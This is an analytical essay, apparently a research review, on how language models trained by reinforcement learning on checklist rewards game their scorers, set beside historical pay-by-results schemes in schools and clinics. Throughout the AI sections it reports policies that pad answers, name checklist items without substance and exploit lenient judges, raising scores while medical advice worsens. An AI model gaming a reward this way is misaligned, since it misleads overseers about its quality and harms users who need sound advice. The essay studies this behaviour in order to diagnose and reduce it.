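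GRPO doesn't make a policy dislike risk, so dropout can't succeed through the caution that makes the teacher balance two subjects. Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO divides by the spread of scores, dropout shrinks every answer's average lead over its group by the same proportion, but some leads vary more than others from step to step. Suppose two answers are each 4 points ahead of the group average, one because of a single 4-point item and the other because of four 1-point items. With half the items dropped at random, both lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. A trick that satisfies one item therefore gives a noisier signal than a broad improvement, and the policy may learn it more slowly. The researchers offer this explanation as an intuition, and their experiments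 don't establish it.

Near-duplicate items weaken the method. One training list, for a question about the age at which children get a common elbow injury, has one item for linking the risk to loose ligaments and another for the exact phrase "ligament laxity". If each has an even chance of being dropped, both disappear only a quarter of the time. *Block dropout* groups items with similar wording and drops each group together. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six main comparisons. However, the largest gain again comes from the 4B medical runs, where block dropout scored lower than ordinary dropout in an earlier pair of runs (25.1 against 26.2).

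Random dropping also treats vital items like any others. In the fever case, it would leave "seek urgent care now" out of the score about half the time, and on those steps the long answer that omits this advice would beat the short answer by even more. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting vital items but didn't test this.

### Writing new items during training

Dropout can only choose among items already on the list. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add new ones as the policy changes. Repairing lists before training relies on guesses about how a policy might cheat, whereas this method looks at what the policy is actually writing:

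1. For each prompt, the policy writes eight answers, and so does a *control model*. The control is either the original model or the policy as it was one step earlier.
2. Another language model compares the answers in pairs, with the existing list in view. It looks for differences that the list doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into new items with weights.
3. It merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new items.
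4. The judge scores the policy's answers on the old and new items together, and GRPO updates the policy.

One of their example questions is how to test for carbon dioxide, and under its scoring list an answer earns 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility still gets full marks. Someone writing the list in advance would be unlikely to think of that fact, but comparing the answer with one that leaves it out can reveal the padding.

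Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding items. Suppose the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum of yes/no items, some of which are missing from the list. The difference between the training update the policy gets and the one it should get is then at most:

(typical size of the policy's gradient) × (total weight of the missing items)

The gradient here measures how strongly the probability of an answer responds to changes in the model. Adding a missing item lowers this upper limit but doesn't guarantee a better update in any particular case. The argument also assumes that quality is a sum, so it doesn't cover compensation.

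The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human-written lists, separately for everyday requests and expert science questions. The first two result columns come from the everyday requests, and the last comes from the science questions.

| Items used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | Corrected for length | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 34.7% |
| Human-written list | 46.4% | 28.0% | 36.2% |
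| List plus the same general items for every prompt | 44.4% | 30.3% | 36.6% |
| List plus new items from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 33.6% |
| List plus new items, original model as control | 54.0% | 31.5% | 37.6% |
| List plus new items, previous step as control | 55.0% | 30.4% | 38.1% |

Most of the rise in win rate from 46.4 to 55.0 percent disappears after correcting for length. With the previous step as the control, the corrected win rate is almost the same as with a fixed set of general items, which is far simpler to use. With the original model as the control, it is slightly higher. Comparing two answers does seem to produce better items than looking at one, since it gave higher scores on all three measures.

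The choice of control also limits what the method can find. Under its instructions, the comparing model must base each new item on one of the answers, not on its own knowledge. If the policy and the control recommend the same wrong dose, the comparing model has no difference to turn into an item. A control from the previous step is especially likely to share the policy's faults, because one update changes a model very little.

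### Moving weight toward missed items

A designer can also keep the list and change how much each item counts. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, divide training into stages and adjust the weights between them. Each item belongs to one of four severity levels: nice to have, should have, must have, and errors that an answer must not contain. The method groups items by severity and by whether, and how, they depend on a particular fact in the prompt, such as the patient's age. After each stage, a separate round of marking measures how often the policy fails the items in each group:

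adjustment = old adjustment + step size × (group's failure rate − average failure rate)

new weight = base weight × e^(adjustment)

Suppose the base weights are 1, 2, 4 and 8 and the step size is 0.5. If the policy fails a group of must-have items 70 percent of the time, compared with an average of 50 percent, the adjustment rises by 0.1 and the weight goes from 4 to about 4.4. Two rules protect the order of severity. First, no adjustment may exceed the smallest gap between neighboring levels, so in this example no weight can more than double or fall by more than half. Second, among items that depend on the prompt in the same way, a more severe level must always weigh more than a less severe one. A policy can still make up for failing one must-have item by meeting several nice-to-have ones.

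Changing an item's weight doesn't help when the judge gives credit for it wrongly. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that a judge had marked as meeting an item and removed the content the item required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82 percent of the time. MetaRubric therefore also rewords vague items between stages, accepting a new wording only if it improves agreement with stronger judges and keeps the original meaning. During training, an answer earns credit for an item only to the extent that it contains the required content and supports it. The table shows results for 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on the accuracy items of HealthBench Hard and on questions about dental X-rays.

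| Training | HealthBench Hard | Dental X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| Fixed list, GRPO | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Fixed list, Dr. GRPO | 13.28 | 25.72 |
| MetaRubric | 13.02 | 26.35 |
| Retraining on MetaRubric's final list | 9.04 | 21.78 |

MetaRubric clearly beat GRPO with a fixed list, but so did Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm that also kept the list fixed. When Fan and Yoon froze both the wording and the weights but kept most other parts of their method, the scores fell by 3.17 and 4.40 points. Changing the list therefore seems to help within their system, although they ran each setup only once and the gain doesn't come from the weights alone.

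The last row matters most to the case for change. Training a new model on the finished checklist recovered only 5 percent of the gain on HealthBench Hard and 21 percent on dental X-rays, and did worse than GRPO with the original checklist. If MetaRubric had simply produced a better checklist, it should have helped a new model too. Fan and Yoon suggest that the finished checklist's emphasis suits the errors a policy makes late in training, not those it makes early on.

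Changing the weights can also backfire. Yang and colleagues tested POW3R, which gives more weight to items that some answers in a group meet and others miss. It averaged 27.0 on the medical test, compared with 28.2 for fixed weights, perhaps because the items it weights more heavily include those the policy is learning to game. MetaRubric instead shifts weight toward failures, but under GRPO extra weight can't help with an item that every answer in a group misses.

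### What people are owed

Unlike a policy, students and clinicians have a claim to know how their answers will be scored. A student can't prepare for a secret rule and may fail because of it, and a hospital can't organize its work around a standard nobody has announced. Supporters can answer that the scorer doesn't have to hide everything. In the coin-toss example, the teacher knows both subjects and both possible pay rules. Teachers in England knew what the phonics check would cover and lacked only the pass mark. An exam board can publish the syllabus and sample questions, then release the mark scheme afterwards so that students can appeal.

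Random weights are harder to defend as fair. Two teachers who put in the same effort, one stronger in arithmetic and one in writing, could receive different pay because a coin toss set the weights, even if the toss was announced in advance. This may be acceptable for a small bonus, but it is a poor way to decide who qualifies as a doctor. Drawing items at random from a published bank is easier to justify, especially if everyone in the same year gets the same items.

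People can also work out a fixed secret rule once they have seen enough scores. Each score on an additive checklist gives one equation for the weights. With seven items, a person who knows which items each piece of work met can calculate all the weights from the scores of seven suitably different pieces. Keeping the rule hidden for long therefore requires either changing it or giving people less feedback, and feedback is much of a checklist's value to learners.

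Changing the rule doesn't help with faults that no version of it covers. If the fever checklist has no item against harmful home remedies, no random selection of its items will penalize them. The comparison method can add such an item, but only if one answer recommends a harmful remedy, another doesn't, and the comparing model identifies that difference as important.

Changes also make scores harder to compare over time. In training, a developer can avoid this by testing every version of the policy on the same full list, as Yang and colleagues did. Schools can't reuse a list because children in later years would know the words. The Department for Education's *Phonics screening check attainment* explains that each year's words may differ slightly in difficulty, so the required mark may have to differ too. In 2026, the mark changed for the first time, from 32 to 31, and the share of children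 reaching the standard rose from 80 to 82 percent. How much of that rise reflects better reading depends on how accurately the testing agency judged the difficulty of that year's words.

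## Where the harm comes from: the judge, the list or the adding up

Several research groups have trained models on checklist scores and found that the scores rose while the answers got worse, but they explain this differently. Mahmoud and colleagues blame judges that give credit too easily and checklists with few items that penalize errors. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for a missed decision with easy extras. The cause matters to developers because a stronger judge costs more at every training step and may help little if the problem is the weighted sum.

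### A higher score and worse answers

The ProRubric experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) test the adding up most directly. They use two measures from HealthBench, both out of 100. *Coverage* is the score on items written for each question, the kind of list used in training. The other measure is the score on 34 items that physicians had agreed on, which the researchers kept out of training. These items assess whether an answer suits the particular user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in other text.

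The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 300 steps, using three random seeds for each method. Doubao-mini, a small model from ByteDance, judged the answers during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the finished models. Training on the plain sum raised the 4B model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its score on the physicians' items from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's score on those items fell from 62.5 to 29.5. ProRubric, which gives credit for groups of items instead of single ones, reached 36.8 with the 4B model and 45.8 with the 8B.

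One test message reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The model trained on the plain sum replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the physicians' two items for the case, while the ProRubric model met both in 5,277 characters.

Judges that saw no checklist also mostly preferred the 4B model's medical answers from before it was trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the earlier answers 66 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred them 94 percent of the time.

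The problem would not have shown up in common benchmark scores. Across seven tests of medicine, science, writing and dialogue, the 4B model averaged 39.2 before training, 45.6 after training on the plain sum and 46.9 after training with ProRubric. ProRubric did slightly worse than the plain sum on ResearchQA, which rewards covering a topic broadly.

### Changing one part of the training at a time

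To find the cause, the researchers retrained the 4B model with one change at a time. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Training | Physicians' items | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Items grouped, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Whole list scored at once, from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
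| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Plain sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Plain sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Every reward that no longer credited items one by one did better than the plain sum, even when the wording stayed the same. Tripling the weight of critical items and setting duplicates and formatting items to zero did not help. This is good evidence that the way items earn credit matters.

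It doesn't show that items must be all-or-nothing. Letting the judge give each group partial credit, on a scale of four grades, produced almost the same result as ProRubric's yes/no verdicts. A 1 to 10 rating of the whole list also did as well as ProRubric and didn't require rewriting the list.

It also does not show that the sum explains most of the harm. Scores on the physicians' items fell 28.1 points under the plain sum. Grouping recovered 8.9 points and ProRubric 10.8, so more than 60 percent of the loss remained in each case. Something other than adding up must account for much of that remainder. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the sum between groups, where gains in one group can still offset losses in another, but the single-group version has no such sum and scored 36.9.

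The test of shorter answers is also weaker than it looks, because halving the length limit made answers 42 percent shorter but still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The test shows that moderate trimming doesn't help, but not whether quality would have dropped as much if answers had stayed as short as the untrained model's.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with an estimate of an answer's quality based on the whole pattern of verdicts. To make this estimate, a model predicts how difficult each item is and how well it separates good answers from poor ones. Training on the estimate raised checklist scores by 1.7 points over the usual GRPO reward, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points on hard items. These scores can't show whether the answers improved in ways the checklists miss.

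### Holding the model near its starting point

Developers often limit reward hacking with a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the policy's word probabilities move away from the original model's. The coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. The table gives the score on the physicians' items, then coverage.

| β | Plain sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 / 32.1 | 36.8 / 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 / 28.8 | 36.9 / 30.2 |
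| 0.01 | 27.9 / 27.7 | 48.0 / 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 / 28.4 | 53.6 / 28.4 |

With the plain sum, the penalty restored the physicians' score only at the highest setting, and it did so by keeping the model from learning much. Coverage there was less than 2 points above the untrained model's. The two weaker settings were worse than no penalty, because they lost most of the coverage gain and did not remove the harm. ProRubric with β at 0.01 is a better compromise, because it kept almost half of ProRubric's coverage gain and lost only 6 points on the physicians' items.

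Still, every reinforcement learning variant that learned anything ended below the untrained model on the physicians' items. ProRubric reduced the damage but didn't improve on the untrained model by this measure. The untrained model also does poorly, since its coverage of 26.6 means it leaves out most of what is on the physicians' lists.

Only ordinary imitation improved both scores. The researchers fine-tuned the 4B model on example answers from the RubricHub dataset, each the highest-scoring of six on the checklist. The model reached 66.3 on the physicians' items, and its HealthBench coverage matched ProRubric's. Choosing answers by checklist score is therefore not harmful in itself. The harm seems to start when a policy keeps searching for whatever scores highest. However, imitation lowered the 8B model's score on difficult science questions by 12 points.

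The harm also came early. In a repeat of the 4B runs, the plain sum cut the physicians' score from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50. ProRubric still scored 50.3 at that step but fell to 35.3 by step 300, which means that much of its advantage was in delaying the loss.

### What the edit test can show

The researchers had already seen signs of this problem when they edited the untrained model's answers. Under the plain sum, naming an item without analyzing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore gain about 6 points by replacing its most important advice with an empty mention. Naming only the general topic added nothing, so the reward was for specific terms.

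These figures fit the argument about fixed weights, but also the other explanations. An empty mention can earn points because the item requires only a mention, which is a fault in the list, or because the judge awards points without the explanation the item requires.

The small score drop after deleting the key advice is just as ambiguous. In the car accident checklist, the item on urgent warning signs is worth 10 of 233 points, or 4.3 out of 100. When Fan and Yoon removed required content from answers, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for it 82 percent of the time. With a judge that lenient, the deletion would lower the score by only 0.8 points on average, close to the observed 0.9. The two studies used different judges, so this is only an illustration, but a lenient judge could produce the same small drop as a bad formula. The drop was also no larger than the change from paraphrasing alone.

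### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

If the harm comes from items that an answer can satisfy with a mention, it should be worst in the fields where items are easiest to satisfy that way. The researchers trained a 4B model in each of four fields and scored its answers to 200 prompts. The physicians' items cover only medicine, so the judge used four general questions instead: whether the answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material, and separates what is known from what is uncertain.

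In the table, the first two number columns show how much this score changed after training. The next two show how much an edit raised the additive reward before training.

| Field | Plain sum | ProRubric | Naming an item | Adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
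| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Medicine fits the prediction best because it had the largest reward for naming items and the largest drop in answer quality. Science items often ask for a derivation, which a model can't fake by using the right term. Naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 science cases. Science answers still got worse, apparently because correct but unrequested material earned points. A model is encouraged to add empty mentions when items accept them, and to pad its answers with real content when the list of worthwhile points is long.

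Writing doesn't fit this pattern, because adding substance earned nearly as much reward there as in medicine and made answers more redundant, yet training improved the score. The researchers don't explain why. Four fields are also too few to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of its checklist design. Science prompts had 7.5 checklist items on average, some with negative weights, while prompts in the other fields had 27 to 32 items with positive weights.

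The falls in science and dialogue may not be harm in the way the fall in medicine is. In dialogue, most of the loss was on the question about redundancy, and both judges that compared whole answers preferred the trained model. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in 90 percent of the pairs it decided. On the prompts they compared, the trained answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges evidently weighted those qualities differently.

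### The evidence against the judge

Some of the same reversal appears when researchers look only at wrong verdicts. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, the training reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger judges fell. In their deletion test, a newer judge, GPT-5.4-mini, still gave credit 70 percent of the time after they deleted the required content, compared with 95 percent when they deleted only generic statements.

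In the dropout experiments of Yang and colleagues, almost all of the weak judge's errors were in the policy's favor. Late in training without dropout, the weak judge gave credit that the stronger judge refused on about 40 percent of all items in the medical test. The opposite disagreement never affected more than 3.1 percent of items. The policy can learn to exploit one-sided mistakes like these, whereas random mistakes would make the reward noisy.

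A flawed judge can cause harm without any change to the list or the formula. Wang and colleagues showed this by building a bonus for self-praise into a judge. Their model scored 31.7 on a test of instruction following before training, 33.3 after training without the bonus and 23.7 after training with it.

The judge can't be the whole explanation either. Mahmoud and colleagues found that rated medical quality fell 58 percent less with the strong judge than with the weak one, but the trained model still lost to the untrained one. The strong judge also applied a plain sum, so the rest of the drop could come from the list, the formula or the judge's remaining mistakes.

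*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't rule out the judge as a cause. It shows that the ranking of methods stays nearly the same when another model scores the finished answers, but Doubao-mini supplied the reward in every training run it compares. In the paper's data, Doubao-lite, a model from the same family, passed the untrained model's answer on 27.5 percent of all the physicians' positive items where DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it. After training on the plain sum, that share was 44 to 46 percent. The policy may have learned to exploit this family of judges by writing answers they overrate.

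### The evidence against the list

Mahmoud and colleagues had only correlational evidence that missing penalties do harm, and they suggested adding targeted items against errors as a next step. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, ran such tests with the same starting model and medical prompts but a different judge. They describe a normal checklist reward as measuring *recall*, the share of the wanted points an answer contains, but not *precision*, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct.

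Their reward, FORK, measures both:

1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence.
2. Each item has one unit of credit, which it divides equally among the sentences that address it. If four sentences repeat the advice to seek urgent care, each gets a quarter.
3. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets for that answer.
4. The judge separately checks whether each sentence is correct.

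The basic version then combines the two by their harmonic mean:

reward = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a padded answer has a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.1, while a focused one has 0.4 and 0.5. A simple average gives both 0.45. The harmonic mean gives the padded answer 0.18 and the focused one 0.44, because a high value of one measure can't make up for a very low value of the other.

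The last column of the table shows how often GPT-5.4, judging without a checklist, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length (characters) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | n/a |
| Plain sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Plus two general items on padding and errors | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3% |
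| Plus extra weight on absence items | 36.4 | 24.2 | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| Plus new items written during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 8,736 | 10.6% |
| Comparison of whole answers | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0% |

Adding absence items to a sum barely helped, probably because each is a yes/no flag. An answer fails "every part is needed" whether it has one padded sentence or thirty. Once all 16 sampled answers fail, the item gives GRPO no training signal. Under FORK, by contrast, every extra useless or false sentence lowers the reward.

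This result supports a modified version of the list explanation. The reward needs to include what an answer should avoid, but a few more flags aren't enough. The formula seems to matter less than the measurement here. When Ryu and colleagues used a simple average of precision and recall, the trained model's precision was 55.3, higher than with the harmonic mean, but its recall fell to 26.2. Adding the two scores gave a worse balance but did not bring the padding back. The researchers didn't report how often the judge preferred that model's answers.

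FORK's win rate partly reflects a standard it shares with the final judge, which is also instructed to mark down long answers with errors. When given different instructions from another study, the judge still preferred FORK's answers 84.8 percent of the time, so the result doesn't depend on the original wording.

An appendix to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also gives the list more importance than the paper's main argument does. The researchers added one general item to every checklist, covering whether the answer deals with the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking. Under the plain sum, this raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping the items did. With ProRubric, it rose from 36.8 to 43.1. The researchers set this result aside because the new item covers nearly the same things as the physicians' items.

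That is a fair reason not to credit the result to their method, but it still shows that a missing item can matter as much as the formula. The item held between a sixth and a third of all the points, depending on the number of groups, which may explain why it had more effect than the general items in Ryu and colleagues' test. Even so, answers stayed very long, averaging 10,600 characters.

### Why each repair helps

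The explanations are compatible because they describe different steps in the same process. Suppose a trained model answers the parent of the feverish baby with a page on clothing and feeding, then adds that a doctor may be able to help. The judge wrongly counts this as advice to seek urgent care. No item on the list penalizes the delay or the padding, and the home-care tips add points. A stricter judge, a penalty for useless sentences, or a requirement that items be met together would each lower this answer's score.

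The repairs also overlap. Joint requirements reduce the gain from wrong credit, so grouping could help even if adding up did little harm by itself. Because of this overlap, the improvements can't be added together. A strong judge removed 58 percent of one loss and ProRubric removed 38 percent of another, but using both wouldn't necessarily remove nearly all of the loss.

The grouping experiments also changed the judging task, although the wording stayed fixed. The judge read a whole group and returned one verdict, instead of marking each item separately for a program to combine. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often accept a compound requirement when only part of it is met, and a group of ten items is a very large compound requirement. In the GEAR experiments, Lv and colleagues did combine separate item scores with a formula, which also beat the plain sum, but mostly on checklist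 measures.

The evidence so far suggests that the sum makes gaming easier but probably isn't the main cause of the harm on its own. Most of the loss on the physicians' items remained after the sum was removed, and penalizing each bad sentence produced answers that judges preferred to the untrained model's. These results come from different models and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

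### What could still change the picture

Nearly all of this evidence relies on language models as judges, and the size of the harm varies greatly with the judge. The table shows the scores that three judge models gave the same 4B systems on the physicians' items.

| Final judge | Untrained | Plain sum | Items grouped | Whole list at once | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 34.9 | 36.7 | 36.8 |
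| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 22.4 | 21.6 | 20.3 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 73.9 | 77.8 | 75.9 |

All three judges ranked the plain sum last, so its disadvantage is fairly well established. But under Doubao-lite the loss was only 8 points, and ProRubric with partial credit scored 78.7, slightly more than the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). It did worse on items about how complex an answer should be (0.45 against 0.57), which is a weakness in a study of overlong answers.

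The tests of formulas and lists also used small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, though Mahmoud and colleagues found similar exploitation of a weak judge at up to 32 billion. A larger model may satisfy hard items often enough to learn from them, which would reduce the pull toward easy ones.

Each test scores a single reply, which may explain some of the padding. A doctor would ask how old a baby is before giving advice, and a chatbot could do the same. If it can't wait for the answer, covering every possibility in one long reply is more reasonable.

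### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could cross the three suspected causes in one experiment, with two versions of each:

| Part of the training | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | weak, such as GPT-4o-mini | strong, such as GPT-OSS-120B |
| List | the original items | the same items, plus absence items with a third of the total weight |
| Formula | plain sum | groups that earn credit only if every item passes |

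The absence items should be specific to the prompt and cover padding, buried advice and likely false claims. In every run, the judge should mark each item separately, and a program should apply the formula. Otherwise, changing the formula would again change the judge's task.

Eight combinations with three seeds each make 24 runs. In the ProRubric experiments, scores on the physicians' items typically had a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points across seeds. With 12 runs on each side of every comparison, the standard error would be about 1 point, so an effect of 5 points would stand out. Mahmoud and colleagues' runs each took about a day and a half on 16 processors. At that pace, all 24 runs would take about 36 days on one such cluster.

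Physicians should compare the final answers with the untrained model's, without knowing which model wrote each one. The researchers should also compare runs at the same level of coverage, because a method that teaches the model very little will look safe, as the KL penalty did.

If the judge is the main cause, the strong judge should protect quality with either list and either formula. If missing penalties are the main cause, the fuller list should help even with the strong judge and a plain sum. If the plain sum is the main cause, grouping should help about equally in all four combinations of judge and list. If grouping instead helps a lot with the weak judge and hardly at all with the strong one, it works by limiting the damage from wrong verdicts.

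Another pair of runs could keep the plain sum but replace the absence flags with FORK's penalty for each useless or false sentence. This would test whether the list needs more items or a penalty that grows with the number of such sentences.

In a smaller version that needs no training, the researchers could apply the edit test to all eight rewards and measure how much each one drops after removing the key advice. If the drop under the plain sum were much larger with the strong judge, the 0.9-point drop in the original test would reflect Doubao-mini more than the adding up.

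## Whether paying schools and clinics by checklist improved the work or only the score

Payment by checklist may be worthwhile even if it leads to some gaming. A school that drills its pupils for an inspector may still teach more of them to read, and a clinic that rounds blood pressure readings down may still check more patients than it used to. Defenders therefore have to show that the improvement in the work outweighs the harm from gaming, not that nobody cheats. Critics reply that often only the score improves.

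Training experiments can't settle this question for people, but governments have rewarded schools and clinics for meeting yes/no items since the 1860s. Four of these schemes produced enough evidence to compare the gains with the harm.

### Payment by results in England

A commission appointed by the British government in 1858 to study schooling for the poor reported that most children in elementary schools learned reading, writing and arithmetic badly or not at all. Robert Lowe, the minister responsible for schools, responded by tying schools' grants to what pupils could do. Under *The 1862 Revised Code*, the Committee of Council on Education offered a school up to 12 shillings a year for each regular day pupil over six. Four shillings depended on attendance and eight on a yearly examination by a government inspector. Each such pupil "forfeits 2s. 8d. for failure to satisfy the inspector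 in reading", and the same sum for writing and for arithmetic. A shilling was 12 pence, so each failure cost the school a third of the eight shillings for the examination.

This was a checklist of three yes/no items with equal weights, so a fluent reader earned the school no more than one who barely passed. Pupils could enter at any of six levels, called standards, which ranged from reading words of one syllable to reading a newspaper paragraph. They could not enter at the same standard twice, even after failing. The inspector could also cut a school's total grant by between a tenth and a half for poor teaching or discipline.

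*Payment by Educational Results* (Rapple, 1990) collects what inspectors saw over the next 35 years. School managers often gave teachers a small salary plus a share of the grant, so a child's failure could mean less food for the teacher's family. For years, inspectors had to test reading from a book the school already used, so many teachers chose a short, easy one and drilled it until most pupils knew it by heart. One inspector liked to tell a fluent reader to shut the book and carry on, which the child proudly did. Other inspectors asked children to read backwards.

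Schools taught less of the subjects that earned them no money. In 1864, an inspector reported that grammar, geography and history had almost disappeared. In 1871, a teacher in Bristol wrote in the school log that unpaid subjects took a quarter of the school's time and kept the pupils well informed, but lowered the pass rate. The teacher would now, "against my inclination", cut them back.

Teachers also managed which children the inspector saw. They told some slow pupils to stay at home on inspection day, until an 1875 rule required schools to present for examination every child who had attended often enough. Pass rates then tended to fall. Able pupils took exams at easy standards year after year, because a higher standard earned the same grant and they were more likely to fail it. One inspector described infants with whooping cough and smallpox whose mothers had carried them in for a grant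 of 6s 6d.

The poet Matthew Arnold, a school inspector for 35 years, attacked the plan before it began. He compared it to making generals inspect their soldiers' ammunition pouches while the army marched toward disaster. By 1867, when the government started paying for extra subjects, he thought schools had learned how to get children to pass the examination without really being able to read, write or calculate. He wrote that in this game "the teachers will in the end beat us", and he expected the same to happen with geography and grammar.

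Defenders could point to the yearly grant, which fell from £813,441 in 1861 to £636,806 in 1865 although attendance rose every year. They also argued that the scheme helped slower pupils. Teachers had concentrated on the top class before 1862, but now every child was worth the same money to the school. Several inspectors reported that weak pupils were getting individual attention for the first time, and that teachers had begun visiting the homes of absent children. One inspector wrote in 1869 that reading, writing and arithmetic had become more accurate. Another accepted that these subjects might have improved in middling schools but believed that losses elsewhere outweighed the gain.

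The reports Rapple quotes support a more mixed verdict than his conclusion that the scheme was a disaster. The early savings are certain. The extra attention to weak pupils is plausible, because even some of the scheme's critics reported it. Nobody can say how much reading improved, because the only measure was the examination that schools were paid to get pupils through, and pupils could pass it from memory.

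Officials spent three decades trying to repair the rule. They added paid subjects in 1867 and 1875, and schools taught them, often as lists of stock answers. When an inspector asked a geography class what language people spoke in Australia, the teacher objected that the question was unfair. In 1882, officials added a graded "merit grant" for work above a bare pass, and critics soon accused inspectors of awarding it unevenly. From 1890, inspectors could test a sample of pupils, and from 1895, they could replace the annual examination at good schools with visits, usually unannounced. The government abandoned the system in 1897.

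### The share of pupils who pass

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 applied a similar rule to schools across the United States. Each state set a "proficient" mark in reading and mathematics. Schools had to raise the share of pupils who reached it to 100 percent by 2014, overall and within groups such as pupils from poor families. Schools that repeatedly fell short faced sanctions, which could end with their staff being replaced.

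A school judged this way gains most by helping pupils near the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 60, a pupil's score varies from day to day around their usual level with a standard deviation of 10, and extra lessons raise that level by 5 points.

| Pupil's usual score | Chance of passing before | Chance after extra lessons | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 1.7 points |
| 57.5 | 40.1% | 59.9% | 19.7 points |
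| 80 | 97.7% | 99.4% | 1.7 points |

All three pupils learn the same amount from the lessons, but giving them to the middle pupil raises the school's expected pass rate about 12 times as much. A school with few spare hours therefore has a strong reason to spend them all on that pupil.

Chicago's schools seem to have responded this way. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) compared pupils tested just after a reform with pupils who had similar earlier scores and were tested just before it. They studied the 2002 law and similar rules the city introduced in 1996. After each reform, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. The required standard differed between grades and years, and the pattern of gains suggested that teachers shifted attention toward pupils near the current standard.

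In Victorian England, by contrast, weak pupils seem to have gained attention. The six standards probably explain much of this, because a teacher could enter a weak child at an easy standard, which put a pass within reach of most children. The ban on repeating a standard worked against this, since a child who failed had to try a harder one the next year.

Higher scores in Chicago after the 1996 reform don't prove that pupils learned more. Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) found that scores rose sharply on the test that carried consequences, but younger pupils did no better on a state test that carried none. Schools also placed more pupils in special education and spent less time on science and social studies.

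National evidence on the 2002 law is more favorable. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2011) compared states that were new to such rules with states that already had them, using a national test that had no consequences for schools. By 2007, the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations, a substantial gain for a national policy, and weaker pupils gained too. Reading did not improve. The law therefore brought real learning in one subject, and Chicago's neglect of the weakest pupils was not inevitable.

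### Points for family doctors

In April 2004, the UK's National Health Service began paying family doctors by a much longer checklist, the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF). It started with more than 150 items, called indicators, and supplied 20 to 25 percent of a practice's income, according to Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*. Clinical items were worth up to 550 points in the first two years. *How do individuals’ health behaviours respond to an increase in the supply* reports that each point paid £75 in the first year and £125 in the second. An average practice with full clinical marks therefore earned £41,250 from those items in the first year and £68,750 in the second.

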